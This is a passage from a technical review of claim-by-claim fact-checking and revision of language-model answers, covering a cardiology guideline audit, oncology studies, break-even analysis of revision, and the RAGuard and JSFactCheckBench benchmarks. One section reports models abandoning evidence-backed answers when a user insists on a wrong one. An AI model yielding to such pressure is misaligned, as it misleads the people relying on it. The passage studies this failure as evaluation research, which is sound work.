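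The classification may understate the verifier's precision. Baghirli reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the team had provisionally labelled as real errors, and moved three to the class backed by other sources. This review could lower the count of real errors but not raise it, because it didn't include the claims labelled as verifier mistakes. When GPT-5.4 later judged the same claims against the same passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims labelled as verifier mistakes. If all 113 were real errors, flag precision would be 66%.

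That is an upper limit on the effect of these disputed cases, because two models can misread the same passage. A second clinician would have helped, especially because Joseph and colleagues found that medical experts often disagree about verdicts.

### Smaller passages and narrower searches

| Search | Flags | Real errors | Flag precision | Distinct errors found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables, all guidelines | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
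| Single recommendations, all guidelines | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Single recommendations, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Single recommendations, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

A table of recommendations can contain many drugs, patient groups and grades, so a search for one of them may rank the whole table poorly. Splitting the table into smaller passages makes the relevant line easier to find. With smaller passages, the verifier flagged nine more real errors, but also four more claims that were not errors.

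Smaller passages are also easier to take out of context. A line about one heart condition can seem to contradict a claim about another. Restricting the search to the right section removes many of these misleading matches, and this set-up had the highest precision and found the most distinct errors. Restricting the search only to the right guideline made little difference.

However, the improvement of six percentage points is modest and could easily be due to chance, since each set-up had about 150 flags, many of them repeats. The section filter also relied on the researchers' record of which sections they used to write each question. A deployed system might not have that information, since a doctor may know which guideline applies without knowing the section.

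### What correction did to the claims

The researchers classified what happened to each of the 160 distinct claims.

| Outcome | Real errors | Verifier mistakes | Backed by another source | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
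| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The system corrected 38 of the 59 real errors, or 64%. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors. In four other cases, it replaced one error with another.

The reviser weakened claims more often than it damaged them outright. It weakened 17 claims that agreed with the guideline and 11 that had support elsewhere. Masimov and colleagues describe such changes as safe but note that the answers lose content. A doctor who asks for a specific threshold may get a vaguer answer even though the draft gave the correct threshold.

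The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, counting repeats. Of these, 27 were correct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake, and 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 errors from the drafts that the system never fixed
- 17 errors introduced by correction
- 3 claims from another guideline version
- 3 other new errors

Correction therefore caused 35% of the genuine errors that were still flagged at the end.

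### Why the loop can stop at a wrong answer

The correction loop stops when the verifier no longer refutes any claim, or after three rounds. It ended with no claim still refuted in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search. This can happen because the reviser fixed the error, because the reviser made the claim too vague to refute, or because the verifier missed a remaining error.

A false alarm is hard for the reviser, GPT-5.4, to recognize. The published prompt gives it each refuted claim, the verifier's one-sentence reason, and an instruction to fix that problem while keeping everything else. The prompt doesn't mention the guideline passages, so GPT-5.4 apparently has only its memory to judge the objection by. If it changes the claim to satisfy a mistaken objection, the new claim may match the misleading passage, as in the Punic War example, and the loop will stop.

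The audit suggests that this happened fairly often. The researchers linked 44 of the original 606 flags to claims that correction made wrong, but only 17 errors that correction introduced were still flagged at the end. The verifier probably accepted most of the others after the rewrite, so the count of 49 remaining errors excludes them.

A better verifier would have prevented some of this damage. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, would not have flagged 20 of the 44.

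### How far the number of errors fell

The number of flagged errors fell by a factor of about six, from 284 to 49. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced errors by roughly a factor of ten, from 284 to 32, but 284 is a number of claims, while 32 is the number of final answers that still contained at least one flagged error. Those answers contained the 49 errors, three of which were outdated claims, a class that the 284 leave out. Removing those three hardly changes the result.

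Both counts omit errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, Baghirli judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the second judge had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval is wide, from 95 to 963 errors.

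The table adds these accepted errors to both counts.

| Errors included | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Flagged, plus 95 accepted | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| Flagged, plus 452 accepted | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| Flagged, plus 963 accepted | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

On the central estimate, correction removed about a third of all errors, whereas a tenfold reduction would have removed nine tenths. This assumes that errors the verifier accepted stayed in the answers, which is reasonable in most cases because at least two thirds of the answers had no flagged claims and so no reason to be rewritten. The table omits damaged claims that the verifier accepted after rewriting. It also omits errors among the claims labelled unverifiable, because Baghirli's sample came only from claims labelled supported.

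The proportion of faulty answers changes even more. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, but if each of the estimated 452 accepted errors were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

The accepted errors Baghirli found were small but could matter to a patient. Two answers defined an episode of rapid atrial heartbeat as 175 beats per minute or more, while the guideline's threshold is 170. Another presented a Class IIa recommendation as Class I. Masimov and colleagues suggest a separate check that compares numbers and recommendation wording with the retrieved passages, and estimate that it would have caught four of the five errors.

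### Pooling three runs

A single run flagged between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors on average, depending on the search. Pooling the flags from all three runs raised recall to between 71% and 80%. Of the errors a set-up found in any run, it flagged only about 12% in all three. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times when finding errors matters most, which costs about five cents per question at their prices.

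However, GPT-5.4 wrote a new draft in each run, so if an error wasn't flagged in one run, the verifier may have missed it or the draft may not have contained it. Suppose one draft out of three gives a wrong threshold. Even a perfect verifier would flag it only in that run, so its average single-run recall for this error would be one third. The pooled figures show that three drafts contain a wider range of errors than one, but not that checking the same draft three times would find twice as many of its errors.

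The recall figures also count only errors that the verifier flagged at least once. A more direct measure includes the estimated number of errors it accepted. By this measure, the verifier flagged 284 of about 736 errors, a recall of 39%, but the estimate is uncertain and recall could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

Pooling also collects false alarms. Across all runs and searches, 47% of individual flags were real errors, but only 37% of the distinct flagged claims were (59 of 160). The share is lower for distinct claims because the verifier flagged each real error almost five times on average and each false alarm about three times.

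Correcting a claim only if the verifier flagged it with all four searches reduces the share of mistaken corrections but misses more errors. Of the 55 claims flagged with all four searches, 31 (56%) were real errors, compared with 26% of claims flagged with only one. The system would therefore leave 28 of the 59 errors uncorrected and still change 24 claims that were not real errors.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a sharper version of this trade-off in programs that check whether cited papers exist and whether the citation details are correct. Flagging a citation when any of three databases lacked it caught 84% of the bad citations but also flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked it reduced the false-alarm rate to 5% but caught only 25% of the bad citations.

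### A second judge

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, using the same prompt and passages as the original verifier. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors and rejected about half of the flags the audit had labelled verifier mistakes. If the system corrected only claims that both models refuted, flag precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but 50 of the real errors would go uncorrected.

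The second judge can also find errors that the verifier accepted. It refuted 11 of 300 accepted claims, and Baghirli found that three of the 11 (27%) were wrong. Among 89 of the claims that both models accepted, two (2%) were wrong. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few errors, but they suggest that a clinician with little time should start with the claims on which the models disagree.

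Reviewing only the accepted claims that the second judge refuted would catch about a third of the accepted errors and require checking about 4% of accepted claims. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second verifier could catch most of the errors, because the second judge refuted three of the five in Baghirli's sample and marked a fourth as unverifiable. But the sample included every disputed claim and less than a third of the others. At the same error rates, all 300 claims would contain between nine and ten errors, of which the judge refuted three. Reviewing the claims marked unverifiable as well would catch more errors but take more of the clinician's time.

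Disagreement between two models can't reveal an error that both accept. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on claims that had been made false by changing a number or a name. Without any reference text, all three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, about 3 times as often for changed numbers and 18 times as often for changed names. When the models received a trusted reference, these unanimous mistakes disappeared.

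The cardiology judges had guideline passages, but they could still make the same mistakes, because both read the same passages and the second judge was also the model that had written the drafts.

### The earlier oncology study

The cardiology team based its system on the one that Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. That earlier system follows the same steps, with up to three rounds of correction. The main difference is that GPT-4o reads seven guideline passages before it drafts the answer. The system then retrieves new passages for each claim and labels the claim true or false, with no label for unsettled claims. It can also use the question as evidence, so it doesn't reject a patient's details merely because no guideline contains them.

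Medical reviewers checked the verdict on every claim in 215 answers, including those the system had accepted, so recall in this study can include errors that no run had flagged. The table shows the reported percentages of better and worse answers converted to counts.

| Questions | Number | Flag precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 66% | 78% | 10 | 4 |
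| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 100% | 47% | 6 | 0 |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 85% | 46% | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology | 65 | 86% | 52% | 5 | 2 |

A tumour board is a meeting where specialists decide how to treat a patient. The guidelines had no ready-made answer for these cases, which left more room for improvement. The perfect precision on the second set is weak evidence of reliability, because the system changed only seven of the 60 answers.

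Flag precision was higher than in the cardiology study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Vladika and colleagues used drafts based on retrieved text, a different verifier and worked examples in the prompts. The reviewing also varied, with four physicians independently rating the second set and one medically trained team member, under supervision, rating the tuning and tumour-board sets.

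The tumour-board results also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), reported a flag precision of 97%, with 40% of answers improved and 6% made worse. The published version reports a flag precision of 85%, with 50% of answers improved and 7.5% made worse.

The oncology study measured harm from correction, although Masimov and colleagues list it as not having done so. Its reviewers counted the answers that got worse and also checked what happened to true claims that the verifier had flagged. In the tumour-board cases, 17% of these claims became false after rewriting, compared with none in the other three sets.

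How often revision made a wrongly flagged claim false also depended on the model. On the tuning questions, the rate was zero for GPT-4o, 44% for MedGemma 27B (a medical model from Google) and 50% for Llama 3 70B. These percentages come from very few claims, but they qualify Masimov and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier is the limiting factor, because a good reviser can apparently ignore some of the verifier's mistaken flags.

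Vladika and colleagues chose a prompt with four worked examples, which raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered flag precision from 95% to 61%. They preferred the higher recall because they expected the reviser to dismiss false alarms. They also tried combining several verdicts on the same claim, which comes closer to testing repeated checking than the cardiology study's three new drafts do. The overall F1 score rose slightly, but recall fell, so they left this step out.

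The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the published abstract comes from MedGemma on the tuning questions. The main system, which used GPT-4o, detected between 25% and 50% of the hallucinations in the three oncology sets. The reviewers counted other inaccuracies separately.

The team also compared claim-by-claim checking with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. On AMEGA, an automated test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while Self-Refine raised it to 28.3. The two methods did about equally well with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, checking did better, scoring 24.6 against Self-Refine's 21.0. GPT-4o graded all the answers, and a higher score could reflect more complete advice as well as fewer errors.

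## Return or revise: when a correction makes an answer worse

In the cardiology audit, correction fixed 38 distinct errors but also made 15 true claims wrong. The same system could do more harm than good on better drafts, which contain fewer errors to fix and more true claims to make wrong. A short calculation shows when revision stops being worthwhile.

### The break-even point

The calculation uses Polat and colleagues' error formula with simpler letters. A share *p* of the draft's claims are wrong. The verifier flags a share *r* of these, and the reviser makes a share *c* of the flagged ones right. For true claims, *f* is the share that the verifier flags and *h* the share of those that the reviser makes wrong. Repairs outnumber damaged claims when

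$$p\,r\,c > (1-p)\,f\,h$$

Solving for *p* gives the share of wrong claims at which repairs and damage cancel out:

$$p^* = \frac{fh}{rc + fh}$$

The table uses invented but plausible rates: *r* and *c* are both 0.8, *f* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.5.

| Wrong claims in the draft, per 100 | Repaired | Damaged | Net change in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8 | 4.0 | +8.8 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.5 | +1.9 |
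| 5 | 3.2 | 4.75 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 4.9 | −3.6 |

At these rates, revision breaks even when about 7% of claims are wrong. The same checker that improved last year's drafts could therefore make this year's worse if fewer of their claims are wrong. Developers who switch to a better drafting model need to measure repairs and damage again.

When drafts are good, reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra errors. Halving *f* lowers the break-even point to 3.8%, while perfect recall lowers it only to 5.9%. The condition also requires a flag precision of at least *h*/(*c* + *h*), which is 38% here. With 10 wrong claims in 100, 47% of the flags are correct, but with 5 wrong claims only 30% are, which is below the minimum.

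The calculation gives equal weight to repairing a false claim and damaging a true one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, adds a weight for damage and a penalty for the extra computing. If damaging a true claim is twice as bad as leaving a false one, the break-even point in the example rises to 13.5%, so revising a draft with 10 wrong claims in 100 is no longer worthwhile.

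Zhang's experiments show the same effect in models that revised their own answers without searching. Llama 3.1 8B at first got 17% of a set of arithmetic problems right, while Llama 3.1 70B got 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right. When revising, each model corrected 35% of its wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19% of its right answers and the larger one 5%, yet accuracy rose 25.5 points for the smaller model and fell 1.1 points for the larger one. The larger model had far fewer wrong answers to correct, so it corrected 122 answers but spoiled 159. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

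If a draft is already fully correct, revision can only make it less accurate. In one of Polat and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 initially gave the correct value for every physical constant. After checking against a reference list, their accuracy fell to 97.1% and 94.3%, respectively. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but every answer that became wrong had first been incorrectly flagged as an error. Correcting an outdated convention in the reference values eliminated the drop in a rerun.

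### Predicting what a revision will do

The break-even condition gives one answer for a whole set of drafts, but a system could also decide whether to revise each draft separately. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this decision after the search returns evidence but before the reviser writes anything.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered short factual questions from memory. It then received its draft and five Wikipedia passages, with instructions to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. Llama 3.3 70B graded both the draft and the revision. The test used 25,870 questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA datasets.

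The reviser corrected the songwriter of "Going to Kansas City" from Charlie Christian to Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, who were named in the top retrieved passage. For a question about Henry VIII's second wife, the draft answer was correctly Anne Boleyn. The top passage, about a film, confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the reviser changed the answer to her.

A simple rule would be to revise whenever the draft is probably wrong. However, a wrong draft may stay wrong because the passages don't contain the answer, and a right draft may be in no danger because the reviser would keep it. The researchers therefore trained their model on what happened to each draft. It estimates the probability of a repair minus the probability of harm:

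$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{repair} \mid x) - P(\text{harm} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, the draft and the passages together. The system revises when the estimate exceeds a threshold chosen on separate questions.

The table shows results for three search methods as percentages of all test questions. The perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever the draft or the revision is right.

| | Dense search | Keyword search | Keyword search, reranked |
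|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by revision | 9.32 | 10.58 | 13.42 |
| Harmed by revision | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| Accuracy of drafts | 47.38 | 47.38 | 47.38 |
| Accuracy if always revised | 53.65 | 54.63 | 57.75 |
| Accuracy with the learned rule | 54.91 | 55.96 | 58.84 |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 56.70 | 57.96 | 60.81 |

The learned rule closed between 35.9% and 41.4% of the gap between always revising and choosing perfectly. It kept 94% to 96% of the repairs, but also 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. With dense search, which matches passages by meaning, it blocked about 420 of the 790 harmful revisions and about 100 of the 2,411 repairs.

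Predicting the effect of revision worked only slightly better than predicting whether the draft was right. When the researchers trained a similar model to predict correctness, its accuracy was 0.68 points lower with dense search and 0.23 to 0.33 points lower with the other two methods. Only the difference for dense search was statistically significant across training runs. The rule depended on the evidence, because its advantage over always revising almost disappeared when the researchers gave it passages retrieved for a different question.

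Many harmful revisions came from passages on the wrong subject. For a question about the screenwriter of *The Terminal*, the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the reviser replaced the correct name with one of *The Terminator*'s writers. With dense search, the reviser made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong when no passage contained an accepted answer, but only 2.7% when at least three did.

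These results also show why average rates can mislead. With dense search, revision repaired 17.7% of all wrong drafts and spoiled 6.4% of all right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only when more than 27% of drafts are wrong. On TriviaQA, it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.7% even though only 22% of drafts were wrong, because it repaired about a third of the wrong drafts and spoiled fewer than 4% of the right ones. Developers therefore need to measure both rates on the kind of question their system will receive.

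A person graded a sample of 470 pairs of drafts and revisions and found that the revision repaired the draft in 8.5% of pairs and harmed it in 5.7%. The net gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance. The automatic judge found nearly the same rates on these pairs, so the sample probably had a higher proportion of harmful revisions than the full test.

The learned rule also helps less when the reviser rarely makes answers worse. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote and revised the answers, harmful revisions affected only 1.2% to 1.6% of questions, and the rule added less than 0.2 points.

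### Answering again from the evidence

A system can also use the evidence to write a new answer without using the draft. For Llama with dense search, these new answers were correct 49.1% of the time, less often than the revisions. But when a model chose between the draft and the new answer, accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 55.0% when it chose between the draft and the revision. A perfect choice between the draft and the revision would also have given about 57%.

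Kashani Motlagh and colleagues explain that the fresh answers were wrong on different questions from the drafts, so a model choosing between the two had more chances to pick a right answer. A revision starts from the draft and often repeats it. Offering the revision as a third choice produced no significant gain. The advantage of fresh answers over revisions was larger for another model, OLMo 3 7B, at 4.0 to 4.6 points.

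Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, found something similar when a stronger model reviewed a weaker model's work without searching. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised those answers and 89.9% when it answered without seeing them, so its 54-point improvement over GPT-4o-mini did not depend on having a draft to revise. On programming tasks, the stronger model did worse when given the weaker model's code than when given an empty template. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's work, good drafts usually helped it.

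These experiments used multiple-choice questions, short answers and programs. Replacing a whole biography or medical explanation would discard the wording and true details that revision is meant to preserve. A system could instead answer a question about one disputed claim afresh and then decide whether to change that claim, but neither study tested this.

### When a wrong answer outweighs the evidence

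The reviser can also keep a wrong answer when the evidence contains the right one. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, 2026) tested this with four open models on 709 questions that normally require several searches. Each model first answered from memory, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong. They then gave it passages that included the right answer, with or without its own wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The passages and their order were the same in both cases.

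In one version, the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's confident reply. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table counts an answer as lost if the model was right from the passages alone but wrong after seeing the wrong answer, and as gained if the reverse happened.

| Model | Questions | Confident reply: lost / gained | Change in accuracy, points | User insists: lost / gained | Change in accuracy, points |
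|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 523 | 102 / 18 | −16.1 | 179 / 7 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17 / 7 | −2.0 | 67 / 5 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 542 | 7 / 1 | −1.1 | 14 / 1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 285 | 10 / 10 | 0.0 | 19 / 9 | −3.5 |

Nemotron was much more susceptible than the others, and it usually lost correct answers by repeating the wrong one. When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer in 34 of its 67 losses and repeated the wrong answer in 19. Measuring accuracy only on the questions it answered would leave out those 34 losses. Huang warns more generally that withholding an answer and correcting it can both raise measured accuracy, depending on which answers count.

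Since every earlier answer was wrong, the experiment measured failures to correct an error, not damage to true claims. In the break-even formula, such failures lower *c*. The version with the insistent user also changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from social pressure.

Presenting the earlier answer less confidently helped. Nemotron repeated it 27.5% of the time when it was stated as fact, but only 7.5% when it was introduced as a "best guess". A reviser's prompt could present the draft this way. But telling models to treat the answer as a hypothesis and verify it first did not consistently help in a smaller test. With this instruction, Nemotron abstained more often and gave 29 correct answers out of 72, compared with 31 without it.

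Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves on about 25 questions. When they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. Giving the models the decisive passage directly raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with giving them a passage that didn't settle the question. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

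The wrong answer's effect on accuracy was less clear in ordinary searches. On 100 questions, the wrong answer made both agents more likely to repeat it, but Qwen3.5's accuracy fell only from 29% to 26% and Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%.

Scoring mistakes can make a correction seem to improve or worsen answers. In a side test by Pagadala and colleagues, all 800 responses were correct, but the scoring program rejected any that ended with a source marker. As a result, a wrong earlier answer seemed to cut the number of correct responses from 154 out of 400 to zero. Polat and colleagues at first measured a rise from 84% to 99% on physical constants, then traced most of it to a program that misread numbers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, examined 12 combinations of model and task in which the scoring program could not read many of the first answers. Changes in readability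 affected the scores more than changes in the answers themselves.

### Safeguards against harmful revisions

The simplest safeguard is to keep the draft unless revision is likely to help. RARR's agreement check blocks edits when it finds no conflict with the evidence. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead used the break-even point to decide whether to edit answers about company finances.

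They measured repairs and damage on practice questions with known answers, then calculated the break-even point, which is the share of required facts a draft must miss before editing is worthwhile. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions, repairing every draft recovered 6.8% of the missing facts but damaged 8.1% of the correct ones, so the break-even point was 54%. For each new draft, the model answers five yes-or-no questions about possible errors, and a statistical formula uses the answers to estimate the share of missing facts. If the estimate is below the break-even point, the system returns the draft unchanged. Otherwise, the model checks a specific part of the draft or evidence and makes only a small addition or replacement.

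The table shows average results for three open models on three datasets. The last column applies the break-even formula to the reported rates.

| Method | Missing facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Break-even share of missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check and rewrite | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% |
| Guo and colleagues' system | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% |

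RARR has no learned rule for when to leave a draft unchanged, but it performed nearly as well as the new system, probably because it also limits the size of its edits. Tests that removed parts of the new system support this explanation. With one model on 135 questions, removing the limit on edits reduced the number of correct answers by 11, while repairing every draft reduced it by 7. Removing the limit also did more harm than repairing every draft on a larger set of FinQA questions.

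A rule for leaving drafts alone can also block useful corrections. In one of Zhang's tests, always revising raised a model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but a learned rule kept it at 56%. In another, always revising lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while the rule raised it to 86%. Zhang calls the results for these rules exploratory because the records don't show that every rule was tested on new questions.

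Another safeguard is to require stronger evidence before changing an answer. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) had a model draft an answer from web snippets, then searched again with the draft in the query. The model could revise its answer only by quoting supporting evidence, and a simple program rejected revisions that shared no key word or number with the quotation. In one case, the draft named the wrong winner of a 2018 oceanography award, and the second search found a list with the right one.

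On 4,326 short questions, the system changed 5.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. It corrected 180 (about 11% of the wrong drafts) and spoiled 8 (0.3% of the right ones), raising accuracy from 63.7% to 67.7%. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy as long as more than about 2.5% of the drafts were wrong. The rejection rules alone can't explain why the system spoiled so few answers, because removing them made little difference in a separate test of 300 questions.

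Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested a milder version of this safeguard by changing the reviser's instructions. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points when they told the reviser to choose whichever answer the evidence supported better, instead of requiring clear support for a change. But a perfect chooser between the original and revised answers would have scored slightly higher with those revisions, so the stricter wording had also prevented some useful corrections.

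None of these studies tested flagging doubtful claims without editing them. Flagging can't turn a true claim into a false one, but false alarms waste the reader's time and may weaken trust in correct statements.

They also did not test asking a person to decide, although both Guo and colleagues and Kashani Motlagh and colleagues recommend human review for important uses. A person could reject many false alarms before they damaged the text, but would need the evidence and time to read it. Reviewers can also accept bad advice, as the specialists in the DeepFact study sometimes did.

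## Misleading and outdated sources: RAGuard and JSFactCheckBench

Many of the harmful revisions in Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' experiments began with a passage on the wrong subject. A search can also return a page that is false or out of date, or an extract that omits the relevant sentence. Two datasets measure how well language models judge claims when the evidence is hard to use. RAGuard supplies Reddit posts, some of which point to the wrong answer, and JSFactCheckBench supplies pages from approved Japanese websites.

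### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated each claim on a six-point scale. The researchers reduced the scale to true and false and left out intermediate ratings such as "half true". About half of the remaining claims are true.

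GPT-4 turned each claim into keywords, which the researchers used to search Reddit for posts through Google. They chose Reddit because its users often write to persuade, whether or not they are right. The collection contains 16,331 posts, about six per claim.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 one claim and one post at a time and asked it to agree or disagree with the claim based on the post. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's answer matched PolitiFact's rating, misleading if the answer contradicted the rating, and unrelated if GPT-4 found nothing in the post for or against the claim. About 16% of the posts were supporting, 11% misleading and 72% unrelated.

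Eight models then judged whether the claims were true. The prompt warned them that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong and told them to use their own judgement. The table shows their accuracy in percent. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Model | No posts | Five posts found by search | Posts collected for the claim | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
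| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

Every model was most accurate without any posts. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points when the models searched the whole collection, 12 points when they received posts collected for the claim, and 28 points when they received only misleading posts.

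The last column shows a worst case. In the ordinary search, the five results included at least one misleading post for 45% of claims, but three of the eight models lost less than 1.5 points.

Misleading posts probably don't explain the whole drop in the third column, because the collection contains more supporting posts than misleading ones. Zeng and colleagues report that unrelated posts also cut Llama 3's accuracy, from 61.1% to 50.2%, no better than guessing. This may be partly because the models had to answer true or false, with no option for unsettled claims. A model that answered "false" whenever a post didn't support the claim would be right about half the time.

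Corrective RAG, a method designed to cope with bad search results, didn't help. It rates the relevance of each document and searches the web when its confidence is low. With Llama 2, accuracy fell from 50.6% without documents to 37.2% with this method. Llama 2 was a poor choice for the test because it did no better than guessing even without documents. But a relevance check also has a weakness here, since a misleading post about the right claim is still relevant.

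The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and their main source of evidence was Reddit. The results therefore don't show that searching the wider web would make a current model less accurate.

### What the "misleading" label measures

Zeng and colleagues describe the "misleading" label as a measure of a post's effect on a model, but they asked GPT-4 whether the post supported or contradicted the claim, not whether the claim was true. A post that repeats a false claim therefore counts as misleading even if it would fool nobody. They also didn't run GPT-4 without the posts, so the labels can't show whether a post changed its answer.

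The scores support this reading. If the label had picked out posts that deceived GPT-4, the closely related GPT-4o should have done badly on them, but it got 46% right, more than any other model. The last column of the table measures how often a model overruled a post that supported the wrong answer. FactCorrector forbids its reviser from using its own knowledge to overrule evidence.

Other models' labels mostly matched GPT-4's. On a sample of supporting and misleading posts, agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, people might not find the same posts misleading.

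Zeng and colleagues also asked four people to judge 64 claims, first from memory and then with one post for each claim. The two with little knowledge of politics did better with the posts, while the two with more expertise did well both times. The models did worse with the posts. But 36 of the posts were supporting and only 20 were misleading, so people could have improved by trusting what they read. The test is too small to show how much better people are than models at resisting misleading posts.

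### Rumours in Japan and approved websites

JSFactCheckBench, which Niwa and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One example is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The researchers collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models and used Llama 3 8B to split them into claims. After they removed duplicates and unintelligible text, 1,913 claims remained.

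Only pages on 1,397 approved web domains could serve as evidence. These domains either belong to public bodies, universities, companies and news organisations, or are cited repeatedly on Japanese Wikipedia. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites so that models couldn't copy a published verdict. An approved publisher can still be wrong or have an interest in the answer, and about a quarter of the pages that annotators relied on came from company domains.

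Three professional annotators labelled every claim as of a stated date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence. The final labels were 48.6% supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% not settled. The other 9.1% were opinions and other statements that could not be checked.

The annotators also marked how each claim related to the question. About 25% of the claims answered it directly, such as a claim that calling an ambulance is free. Another 65% were side details, such as a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment, and the rest were irrelevant.

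The work took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim. The average answer had 11 claims, so checking one answer cost about $85, far more than the Wikipedia-based labels for FActScore.

A claim could be labelled supported or refuted based on one annotator's judgment, because a label backed by evidence overrode "not settled" labels from the other two. Two more annotators later rechecked 50 claims, and all the labels agreed for 94% of them. However, the new annotators saw only the passage behind the original label, so they couldn't tell whether another page contradicted it.

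Twenty-one percent of the claims that the evidence either supported or refuted were wrong. Most of the answers came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, so this rate doesn't describe current models.

### When models have to find the evidence

Niwa and colleagues tested four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models labelled 1,738 claims as supported, refuted or not settled. They received one of four amounts of evidence:

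- no evidence
- the passage that the annotators had quoted
- up to 6,000 characters of the page containing that passage
- extracts of up to 600 characters from as many as ten pages, including the passage

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so refuted claims count as much as the far more common supported ones. The prompt stated the reference date in all these tests.

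| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | Page text | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 |
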